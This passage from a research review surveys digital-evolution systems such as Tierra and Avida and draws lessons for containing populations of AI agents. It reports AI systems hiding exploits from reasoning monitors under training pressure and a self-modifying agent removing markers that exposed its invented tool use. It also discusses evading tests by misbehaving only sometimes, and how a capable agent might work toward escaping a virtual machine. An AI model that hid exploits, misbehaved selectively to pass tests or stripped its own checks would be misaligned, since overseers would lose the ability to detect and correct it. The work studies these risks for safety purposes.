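That offspring is a parasite that can reproduce only with an ancestor nearby. It measures itself, reserves a block of 45 instructions and calls the copying routine. Its own code doesn't contain the routine's label, so the search continues into the surrounding memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If the search reaches a neighbour's copying routine, the parasite's processor runs it. The routine copies whatever program the processor's registers (its small working memory) point to. They still hold the parasite's location and length, so the result is another 45-instruction parasite. Control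 then returns to the original parasite, which splits off the copy and starts again.

The neighbour, or host, loses nothing directly, because its own processor keeps running. But the parasite has only 45 instructions to copy, so it multiplies faster and takes up memory that the host's offspring could have used. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, so their calls fail. Each failure counts as an error that moves them closer to deletion by the reaper. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

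### Resistance, hyper-parasites, cooperation and cheating

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to parasites. Ray tested this by placing a single parasite between two of them. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In the same test with ancestors, hosts and parasites coexisted indefinitely. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, describes one way that resistance worked. The host stopped keeping its length and location in the registers, so a parasite that ran the host's code lost its own length and location too. The host then had to measure itself again for every copy, which took time, but less than it had been losing to parasites. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions appeared that could live with the resistant hosts. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could.

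Then hyper-parasites evolved, which took processor time from parasites. One had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite called the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumped into the hyper-parasite's loop instead of returning control. The loop put the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's registers, so the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction.

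The surviving programs were closely related to one another, and some evolved to depend on their neighbours. One type, 61 instructions long, jumped to a label at the end of a program instead of to its own start. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour, and execution continued from there into the start of the 61-instruction program. This type could therefore reproduce only in groups, but it was 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters with 27 instructions then evolved. They sat between two cooperating programs, caught the processor as it passed from one to the other, and loaded their own location and length into its registers.

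Levy reports that later runs differed in detail, but parasites and an arms race kept appearing, usually within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop. Together with the tests of particular pairs, this is good evidence that interaction alone can produce strategies nobody planned. But it comes from one system, and Tierra's design made borrowing easy, since programs could run each other's code and a label in one program could match a label in any other.

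### Nothing to misspecify

Tierra had no fitness function to misspecify. Its programs evolved to copy themselves in less processor time, but Ray describes much of their evolution as programs finding ways to exploit each other. A better score can correct the kind of exploit that Krcah's jumpers found, but not the kind that Tierra's parasites found, because they exploited other programs rather than a score.

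Ray still had some control through the rules of the world. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short ones have an advantage. When Ray gave long programs an advantage instead, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Preventing programs from running each other's code, as well as from overwriting it, would presumably have stopped the parasites, but Ray would have had to foresee them or wait until they appeared.

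Ray also found it hard to stop evolution. Mutation was the only source of variation Ray had designed, but switching it off was not enough because the population had evolved another. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, which produced new variants without any random bit flips. To study a fixed set of programs alongside parasites, Ray also had to require every offspring to be identical to its parent.

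### The virtual machine as a barrier

According to Levy, Ray originally planned to let programs compete in the real memory of an isolated personal computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. A year earlier, the Internet Worm had spread across computer networks, and a worm that evolved might have been much harder to remove. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two artificial-life researchers whom Ray visited at Los Alamos, suggested running the programs on a virtual machine instead, by simulating a computer that didn't exist.

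Each Tierran instruction is a five-bit code that only Tierra's virtual machine can execute. On a real computer, a Tierran program is just data, and Ray considered it no more dangerous than a text file. The virtual machine also made the system easy to move to new hardware and let Ray design a language whose programs could survive mutation.

*Living Together* (Ray, 1995) recommends always confining freely evolving programs, at least until people understand their potential well. If such programs colonised a network, they might evolve ways to survive attempts to remove them. Ray thought this highly unlikely, because ordinary machine code is probably too fragile to evolve, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this. The essay also warns that confined programs could still do harm, and recommends restricting which devices they can control.

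Containment of code held in Tierra, and none of these accounts reports a program running outside the virtual machine. Containment of behaviour mostly didn't apply, because Ray wanted to see what the programs would do and set few limits on how they could interact. Containment of effects was never really tested, because the programs had no files, network connections or other devices for affecting anything outside.

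This record is weak evidence that a virtual machine would contain a capable AI agent. Tierran programs could not perceive the real computer or reason about it. Evolution can find faults in a simulator without understanding them, as it did with Sims's twitching swimmers, but selection can build on a step only if that step gives an advantage. A program partway to escaping from Tierra would probably have left no more copies than its neighbours. An agent that knows what a virtual machine is could work toward an escape without any reward along the way.

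### Tierra on a network

*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) set out a plan to run Tierra on thousands of volunteers' computers, using processor time their owners did not need. Programs would be able to send messages and copies of themselves between computers. Because owners would mostly use their computers by day, Ray thought programs might evolve to migrate around the planet to stay on the night side.

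The barrier was to be a virtual network. Software that did not evolve would carry all the traffic and connect only to other copies of Tierra. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, when a program tried to move to an address, this software replaced that address with the closest matching address of a participating computer, so a mutated address could not send the program anywhere else. The programs also had no access to disks or to the rest of a computer's memory.

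The network made containing the programs' effects a real problem, because programs could stay inside the virtual network and still clog the real one. Ray planned hard limits on how much each program could send. In case those were not enough, he suggested charging programs for network use so that they would evolve to use less. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the design. Another problem was that programs could sense free processor time, which could reveal when a volunteer was at the keyboard.

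Ray compared the system to email. People can write anything they like in a message, including something malicious, but the mail program only passes it on as data. This is reassuring only if the recipient doesn't treat the data as instructions. An ordinary computer receiving Tierran code met that condition, but a language-model agent would not, because it may do what a message says.

A researcher also deliberately attacked the reserve to find its weaknesses. *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray, 1996) describes how Askenazi tried to replace the wild programs with others that did useful computation for an outsider. Askenazi knew that the extra work would put these programs at a disadvantage, so the first step was to release very fast copiers that were meant to crowd out the wild programs and then destroy themselves, leaving the memory empty. This had not worked by the time Ray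 wrote, because variants that failed to destroy themselves kept reproducing, and the self-destruction evolved away before the job was done. The same selection would act against a self-destruct instruction added for safety, if mutation could alter it.

Ray planned a different safeguard for the programs that people would eventually use. People would look for useful programs in the reserve and breed from them. They would then remove the resulting programs' ability to copy themselves and run them without mutation, so that the programs could not keep evolving once they reached a user.

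### Self-copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether copying could arise without such a program. They filled a simulated world with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, in a minimal language they adapted from Brainfuck.

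In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, then split it and put both halves back. Running a pair could change either half, since the instructions could copy and alter bytes anywhere in the pair. The computer did not score programs, and it never added or removed any, so a self-copier could spread only by overwriting its partner.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The team detected takeovers by measuring how well the population compressed, because a population full of copies compresses much better than a random one. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, so few takeovers came from self-copiers present by chance at the start. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutation. The team concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves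 and each other.

A 2026 follow-up from the same Google group revises that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a direct test for self-copying. It runs a program next to random code for several generations and checks how many of its 64 bytes survive in the copies. They could then count how many programs each method went through, on average, before the first self-copier appeared:

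| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Gradual random mutation, all byte values equally likely | 950 million |
| Gradual random mutation, byte values tuned to favour copying | 1.9 million |

The mutation rate in the last two rows is 1 byte in 200 per step. Interaction was far better at finding self-copiers than untuned mutation, but worse than mutation tuned by someone who knew which byte values were useful, so it is not an especially powerful way to find them. But interaction was necessary for them to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from assembling longer pieces of code out of shorter copied ones, self-copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

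A self-copier can appear without taking over the population. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one hand-written self-copier in a random population, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Watching only for takeovers would have missed most of these self-copiers, because mutation or the programs they were paired with could destroy them before they spread.

How easily self-copying arises depends a lot on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no self-copiers appeared in billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the team could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of it. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10<sup>60</sup> tries. By comparison, one self-copier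 per 29 million random programs is roughly as rare as getting three particular bytes right. Yet when the team planted a self-copier in a SUBLEQ world, it often took over quickly, so a world that never produces self-copiers may still be easy for one to invade.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained self-copiers by running machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor, in an emulator. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues started with random 32-byte Z80 programs and found that self-copying and the ability to solve mathematical problems evolved together. These results weaken Ray's argument that real machine code is probably too fragile to evolve. They don't refute it, since an emulator can tolerate faulty programs that would soon crash an ordinary computer. But it would be unwise to rely on fragility as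 a second barrier in case the virtual machine fails.

### Worlds that stop producing novelty

Ray defined a living system as one that copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, and at first believed that Tierra qualified. Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich adaptation, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community may have become more complex before this happened, but the individual programs generally did not. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* likewise describes both Tierra and Avida as producing great diversity at first and then petering out, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out that Tierra's programs therefore do not meet Ray's definition of life.

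Ray's explanation in the network proposal was that Tierra's world was too simple. A program of 20 to 60 bytes could copy itself quickly, and a more complex one took longer without gaining any advantage. The variety in that world came mainly from the other programs. Ray once started a world with 20 sizes of self-copying program and no evolution, and only eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. With a parasite added, 16 sizes were left after 35 million, including the parasite. This was one comparison, but it suggests that exploitation helped keep the community diverse.

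Tierra's protections may also have limited what could evolve. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) credits the ban on overwriting other programs with allowing prolonged evolution in Tierra and Avida. Programs had no such protection in Core War, an earlier game in which they fought for control of a computer's memory and could freely destroy each other. But the ban also left Tierra's programs relatively isolated, which restricted how they could interact.

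*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that artificial-life models could not match the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that researchers did not understand it well enough to engineer it. The newer work with random code has not clearly changed this. In one of the Forth worlds, different self-copiers were still competing after 20,000 steps, but competition can continue without producing anything new. Cicala and colleagues found that when they divided a world into connected regions with different tasks, programs built on solutions to simple tasks to solve harder ones. That is more promising, although it relies on people to supply the tasks.

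These worlds are a weak test of containment because they stopped producing new kinds of program. Tierra's virtual machine had to contain only the kinds that evolved before then, and most of those were short and did little besides copy themselves. A system that kept producing new and more complex programs would keep testing its barriers in new ways.

With Network Tierra, Ray tried to get past the stall by giving programs a larger and more varied world in which complexity might be an advantage. The starting program ran ten processes in parallel, two that did the copying and eight that gathered data about conditions on other computers. As the programs evolved, the eight split into two groups with different tasks, which raised the number of specialised types from two to three. Ray saw this as a first sign of the kind of change that had produced complex animals, but he also wrote that there was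 no evidence yet to show whether digital evolution could come close to the creativity of biological evolution or would fall ten orders of magnitude short.

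## Controlled experiments with Avida organisms

Ray mostly let Tierra run and then worked out what had happened. Adami built Avida because he wanted digital organisms that biologists could experiment on, as the microbiologist Richard Lenski did with *E. coli* bacteria. Making it reliable took years. Adami told O'Neill that the team would leave early versions running overnight and find in the morning that a programming error had sent evolution in a strange direction.

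An Avida organism is a loop of simple instructions with its own virtual machine. It copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors, and the copy takes over a cell in a shared grid, killing any organism already there. An organism earns extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster, by reading numbers from its environment and outputting the right answer to a logic problem on the experimenters' list. In the standard set-up, each organism runs only its own code, so parasites like Tierra's don't arise.

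Experimenters can start many populations from identical organisms and vary only the random numbers. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) point out in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* that experimenters can also replay any organism's history exactly. Unlike the case reports, these experiments can therefore measure how often something happens.

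### Ofria's test of every mutant

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. One way for an organism to do well under such conditions is to copy itself faster, by performing rewarded tasks. Another is to be robust, so that mutations do less harm to its offspring. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, which meant preventing any improvement in replication rate. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system did this by pausing whenever a mutation occurred and testing the mutant in isolation:

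```
whenever a new copy contains a mutation:
    run the mutant alone and measure its replication rate
    if it replicates faster than its parent: delete it
    otherwise: let it join the population
```

Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected. Later they started to rise.

The cause was the numbers that organisms read during the test. These numbers were random in the population, but the isolated test always supplied the same ones. Some organisms had evolved code that stopped replicating when it received those numbers. The test measured a replication rate of zero, which is not faster than the parent's, so the mutant joined the population. There it received other numbers and replicated faster than its parent had. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator, although the organisms did not need to represent the test or Ofria. A mutation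 only had to make replication stop on certain inputs, and the test then deleted the fast mutants without that mutation.

The system screened only for mutants that performed too well. A check for organisms with a measured replication rate of zero but a growing number of descendants could have exposed the problem early. An organism that truly could not replicate would leave no offspring, so any such case was a sign that the test was wrong.

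Ofria next gave organisms random numbers in the test, drawn the same way as those in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. Organisms now used the random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test without performing it. If it got through, it could still gain the extra speed by performing the task later.

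Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the isolated test and instead tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the real environment, eliminating any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain anything by behaving differently in a test, because there was no separate test.

Lehman and colleagues don't report how many populations did this, so the story is weak evidence of how often organisms evade tests, but it is stronger evidence of why they do. Changing the inputs removed one kind of evasion and another replaced it, as one would expect if the test itself was selecting for organisms that passed it.

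### Why occasional testing may not be enough

A simplified model shows how performing a task only some of the time can pay. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability p, and performing it every time would multiply the organism's speed by 1 + s. Its average speed is then 1 + sp. Suppose also that the experimenters test a share m of all offspring, once each, and remove those they catch performing the task. A share 1 − mp of the offspring survives, so the lineage grows in proportion to:

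```
growth = (1 + sp)(1 − mp)
```

In Ofria's system, m would roughly be the share of offspring with a new mutation, because only a mutation triggered the test.

Take a task that doubles speed (s = 1) and a test that covers half of all offspring (m = 0.5). An organism that never performs the task has a growth of 1. One that always performs it also has a growth of 1, because doubling its speed only makes up for losing half its offspring. One that performs it half of the time has a growth of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, which is the highest possible. In general, the best p is (s − m)/(2sm), or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1. For a task that doubles speed, more testing has these effects:

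| Share of offspring tested | Best probability of performing the task | Growth at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Under this model, occasional testing doesn't necessarily eliminate an advantageous behaviour, even if the experimenters remove every organism they catch. Testing may only determine how often the behaviour occurs, and if it is rare enough, always misbehaving is still the best strategy.

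Testing every organism once can also fail if the reward is large. If a task quadruples speed (s = 3), organisms that perform it a third of the time still grow 1.33 times as fast as those that never do. Testing each offspring three times would remove this advantage, but only if the organisms could not tell the tests from ordinary life and the results were independent.

The model also suggests that a steady failure rate is a warning sign. When p is 0.5, about half of all tests in each generation catch an organism performing the task. If removing the organisms that fail never lowers the failure rate, the remaining organisms are probably much like the ones removed.

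Ofria's final fix avoided the problem by measuring every organism where it lived. But it worked by stopping adaptation, since no organism was allowed to replicate faster than its ancestors for any reason. That suited an experiment in which replication rates were supposed to stay constant. Developers who want agents to become more capable could also measure them where they operate, but they couldn't prohibit every improvement, so they would still need a way to separate the improvements they want from those they don't.

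### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Something similar happened in the training of a language model. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check this reasoning for planned exploits, much as they could check AlphaEvolve's notes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for exploits was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

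Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to exploits became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany exploits became 26% more common. Anyone who counted only the terms would have thought that the problem had more than halved. The share of exploits that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If these features are a fair guide to the number of exploits, unmentioned exploits became about four times as common.

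In a similar Google run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned exploits about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the drop in open discussion, though it comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

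Training one model differs from evolving a population, where selection changes how many copies of each variant exist. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts do not reproduce or form competing lineages. The software also uses the scores to work out which way to change the weights, whereas Ofria's organisms could improve only when a useful mutation occurred.

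Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended searches of both kinds share an abstract core, despite their different mechanisms. In both Ofria's experiment and Google's training run, the pressure acted on a sign of the unwanted behaviour, and the sign became less common while the behaviour continued. Neither result depends on an intention to deceive. In both cases, people discovered the problem by measuring something other than the sign, such as replication in the population or features of the finished solutions.

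This comparison supports keeping some measurements entirely out of selection and training so that they remain informative. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a population of AI agents would learn to evade a test, because neither case involved such a population.

### How often a complex ability evolved

People may fail to control a population because it evades their tests or because they can't predict what it will become able to do. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known Avida experiment on the second problem. The experiment tested whether random mutation and selection could produce a complex ability from an ancestor that could only copy itself.

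The ability was a logic function called EQU, for "equals". It compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For strings of four digits, the inputs 0011 and 0101 would give 1001. Avida's only logic instruction, nand, outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five nands, plus other instructions that move the numbers around in the right order. The shortest program the team could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

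The experimenters also rewarded eight simpler functions. Performing the easiest doubled an organism's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of the same ancestor, and ran them for the equivalent of almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations.

Under these conditions, EQU had nearly even odds of evolving, but nobody could have predicted which populations would evolve it or by what route. In principle, 16 mutations were enough to turn the ancestor into an organism that performed EQU. The actual lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. The resulting programs also varied. Some seemed to depend on only 17 instructions to perform EQU and others on as many as 43. Several simpler functions evolved first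 in every population that evolved EQU, but no particular one was always present just before EQU appeared.

Lenski and colleagues studied one population step by step. EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation just before it destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. To test whether EQU depended on this harmful mutation, the team reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had been necessary.

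Across the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful in five, and in three of those EQU depended on it. This matters for detecting dangerous abilities before they fully develop. A test of the organism at step 110 would have found it less capable than its parent, even though it was one mutation away from the most complex ability on the list. Looking at the code might have helped more, because all but one of the newly evolved instructions that EQU required were already in that line of descent. But an observer would have needed to know how they could fit together.

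The team then withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in every possible combination, and ran ten populations under each of the 36 sets of conditions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when every function earned a reward. The difference was too small to rule out chance. At least one population evolved EQU under every set of conditions, so removing the reward for particular intermediate steps did not reliably prevent EQU from evolving.

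Withholding the reward for *all* of the simpler functions had a much larger effect. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50 populations. These populations tested more genomes than the originals, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor keeping the pieces from which EQU could be built. Zero in 50 doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve this way, since an underlying rate of about 5% could still produce that result.

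For containment, these results suggest that banning one known precursor of a dangerous ability may achieve little if there are many other routes to it. Removing the benefit of every precursor can work, but in Avida that also removed most of what made the evolution interesting. Removing these benefits would be harder for AI agents, because the precursors of a dangerous ability, such as writing code or finding bugs, are often abilities that people want.

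### Chance, history and adaptation

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that replaying the history of life from an earlier point would probably produce very different results. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether the same is true of open-ended AI, because the safety of a search is easier to predict if repeated runs produce similar results. Researchers can run such replays with digital organisms.

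In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami evolved populations in one environment and then moved copies of them to another. The populations adapted quickly to the new environment, but their past still affected how well they did. History mattered more when the two environments were similar, and adaptation when they were different. In either case, populations soon lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment didn't reward.

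A larger experiment by Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, tested whether a longer history is harder to overcome. They started ten populations from the same ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. They took the most common organism from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 of Avida's units of time. Each of these 30 founders then started ten new populations in each of two environments, making 600 in all. One environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

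Bundy and colleagues could then separate the effects of chance, history and adaptation. They attributed differences among populations with the same founder to chance, and consistent differences between the descendants of different founders to history. They measured adaptation as the average change in populations from their founders. They applied this method, which comes from an earlier experiment with *E. coli*, to both fitness (how fast the organisms reproduced) and genome length.

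When the new environment kept the old rewards, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did in the populations that had evolved longest. When it rewarded only new functions, adaptation had a much larger effect than history, even in those populations. Genome length was under little selection, and in both environments it depended mostly on chance and history.

The ten original populations started out identical and then diverged. All of them became fitter, but they reached very different fitness levels, and the gaps between them widened over time. Seven ended with slightly longer genomes than the ancestor and three with shorter ones. The direction of the change in fitness was therefore much easier to predict than the exact level a population would reach or whether its genome would grow or shrink.

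Properties that nobody selects for may therefore be the hardest to predict. For example, if AI agents were bred only for their scores on a coding test, their willingness to respect access limits might behave more like genome length than like fitness. This is only an analogy, and that willingness could turn out to be linked to test scores. If ignoring limits raised scores, selection would strongly favor agents that ignored them.

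The loss of unrewarded abilities is more encouraging, because it suggests that people can remove an ability by making it useless. But in digital organisms this loss depends on copying errors, which gradually damage code that selection no longer maintains. AI agents can copy their notes and tools exactly, so an ability they no longer use might persist as long as someone stores those notes and tools.

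### Mutation rates that evolve

People running a population might also hope to steer it by controlling how much variation it produces. In most Avida experiments, the mutation rate is a fixed setting. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied what happens when each organism has its own rate and passes it to its offspring with small changes.

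The first experiments tested 15 fixed mutation rates to find the best one, with 50 populations at each rate, for about 15,000 generations. With too few mutations, a population rarely finds improvements, and with too many, it can't keep the ones it has. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation, in genomes of 100 instructions.

They then let the rate evolve, starting some populations above the best rate and others well below it. All the populations ended with rates far below the best one, and those that started high passed through it on the way down. The rates did not reach zero, but they came close enough to slow adaptation drastically. Typical organisms in the populations with the best fixed rate ended up roughly 280 trillion times as fit as their ancestor. When the rate could evolve, they ended up about 40,000 times as fit in populations that started high and 17 times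 as fit in those that started low. Fitness could differ this much because every rewarded function doubled an organism's speed.

Clune and colleagues suspected that low rates won because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. An organism that mutates less has healthier offspring immediately, while the benefit of a rare improvement may take many generations to arrive. To test this, they had organisms that mutated at the best long-term rate compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The organisms that never mutated drove the others extinct in all 50 contests, each time in fewer than 40 generations, leaving a population that could not adapt any further.

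This did not happen in every environment. Clune and colleagues also built a much simpler world, in which fitness depended only on how many copies of a certain instruction an organism had. When each step toward the best number made an organism fitter, the populations evolved mutation rates close to the best one. The researchers then added a fitness valley, so organisms had to become less fit before they could become fitter. A narrow valley made little difference, but with wider ones the populations again evolved rates that were far too low.

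The team checked that waiting for improvements was the problem. In a world with a wide valley, they set organisms with the best long-term mutation rate against others with a quarter of that rate. The slower mutators took over in 24 of 250 contests. They won none when the team started a single organism with the better rate on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage did not have to wait.

A population that controls its own variation may thus stagnate without intervention, as some lineages of language-model agents have. But stagnation isn't a dependable safeguard for containment. The populations that started with high mutation rates adapted considerably before they slowed down, and those that started with low rates temporarily raised them. When a language model writes the variations, fewer may be harmful, which would weaken the selection pressure against variation. Developers also have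 a reason to prevent stagnation. Clune and colleagues recommend high, fixed mutation rates for many difficult engineering problems, because rates that evolve tend to fall too low.

### What repeated and what people could steer

Traits under strong selection gave the most repeatable results in these experiments. Fitness rose in all ten of the original populations that Bundy and colleagues evolved, and organisms that never mutated won every contest against those with the best long-term mutation rate. Specific innovations, the routes to them and traits under weak selection were much less repeatable. Even the EQU result is predictable only as a proportion. If a thousand more populations evolved under the same conditions, about 460 would probably produce EQU, but an agent population released into the world is a single run. The people releasing it could still use a reliable estimate of the odds,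 but they would not know which outcome to prepare for.

The interventions that worked mostly changed the conditions that every organism faced. Experimenters could prevent EQU from evolving in their runs by rewarding nothing simpler, remove old abilities by withdrawing rewards, and keep a population adapting by fixing its mutation rate. Ofria's isolated test, which judged mutants one at a time outside the environment they would live in, was much less successful. The two interventions that most clearly restrained evolution, Ofria's final fix and the reward for EQU alone, did so by preventing adaptation that might have been useful.

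Changing the environment repeatedly is a more flexible means of control, but its effects can be hard to foresee. Canino-Koning and colleagues compared populations in constant environments with populations in environments that changed in cycles. Under harsh cycles, organisms evolved genomes in which a single mutation could more easily switch them from one set of tasks to another. They also accumulated stretches of disabled code from earlier rounds of adaptation. An ability that an organism no longer shows may therefore have left traces in its genome, which a test of behaviour alone would miss. Populations that had experienced milder cycles kept more diversity and adapted better to entirely new conditions than those that had experienced harsh ones.

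Some biologists doubt that results from such simple worlds apply to nature. The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala told O'Neill that computers can return only what people put into them. This seems too strong, since nobody programmed Avida's organisms to evade Ofria's test. The biologist Paul Rainey objected that Avida captured little of the complexity of real ecosystems, where organisms keep changing the conditions that select them. According to Adami, for almost a decade every organism in an Avida population had the same environment, and there was only one species. Rainey's objection is more serious for agent populations, because agents interact with each other and with people.

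Lenski and colleagues could count the populations that evolved EQU because they had decided beforehand to reward it and knew exactly what a correct answer looked like. In an open-ended population of agents, the most important abilities may be ones that nobody has thought to look for.

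## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

An Avida organism inherits only its program, and nearly all variation comes from random copying errors. A language-model agent could pass several parts to a successor, including its standing instructions, its notes, the tools it has written and its model's weights. A model can also write the changes itself, sometimes after reading how well the last version did. Researchers have begun to build populations that vary in these ways, although few of their experiments include everything evolution requires.

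### What varies, and what writes the variation

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, classify self-modifying agents by the part that changes. Prompts and memories are text, so people can read them and restore old versions they have kept. Tools are code that an agent writes, stores and reuses. A fault in a tool takes effect whenever the agent calls that tool, even if the agent's reasoning is sound. Some agents can also alter their own design, including any safety checks in it. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did this by removing the markers that exposed invented tool use.

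Changes to weights are the hardest to undo. Training adjusts a vast number of weights together, and Lin and colleagues point out that developers can't reverse this as precisely as they can reverse an edit to text. They can restore a saved copy, but they can't easily remove one unwanted thing the model learned and keep the rest.

The effect of variation also depends on its source. Random errors in code usually break it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, small models reproduced by writing out a program from memory. Of the first 60 copies, 17 contained errors, and none of these could reproduce. In the market experiment of Pilgrim and colleagues, by contrast, a language model reworded prompts about 1,750 times, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round, though many of the answers were wrong.

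A rewriting model may also be given information about how the previous version performed, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model in the market had no such information, so its changes, like random mutations, were not guided by past performance.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran their market ten times under each set of rules, for 25 rounds each time. All 20 agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round they received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

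One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token the agent wrote, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. An agent's average profit per round was therefore:

```
market with fines:         100 − 500 × (share of answers that are wrong)
market with token charges: 100 − (tokens written)
```

An agent broke even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens in the second. The starting agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so in either market they lost a little over 200 units per round and could expect to go bankrupt after about five. The markets started out about equally harsh but led to opposite results:

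| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The prompts show how this happened. In the market with fines, they came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market with token charges, agents inherited instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A language model does long arithmetic much better when it writes out the steps, so an agent that left them out saved money but usually got the answer wrong.

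The comparison with the version without selection makes these results convincing. Accuracy in that version rose by 29 points, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the rewriting model tended to write more elaborate prompts. If it did have that tendency, rewriting alone might account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than without selection, but token use was not. In the market with token charges, accuracy and token use both moved in the opposite direction to any such tendency, so selection is by far the best explanation.

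The agents' ancestry supports this. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the runs without selection, although the software removed agents at about the same rate.

Accuracy fell in the second market because it was linked to token use, which cost money, although the rules didn't penalise accuracy itself. The two traits had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. Genome length in Bundy and colleagues' organisms could drift because selection hardly affected it, but a trait that isn't selected for can also change quickly in a consistent direction if it is linked to one that is. Pilgrim and colleagues chose accuracy and token use because researchers already knew they were linked. Someone running a real market might not know which traits were linked until one of them had changed.

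The silent calculators exploited the payment rules by earning money for mostly useless answers, but no agent devised the exploit, since neither the agents nor the rewriting model knew the rules. Customers who checked the answers would soon stop paying, so this result is most relevant to work that customers can't or don't check. The experiment's design was also very simple, with one model, one kind of task and no contact between the agents.

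### Language models that reproduce

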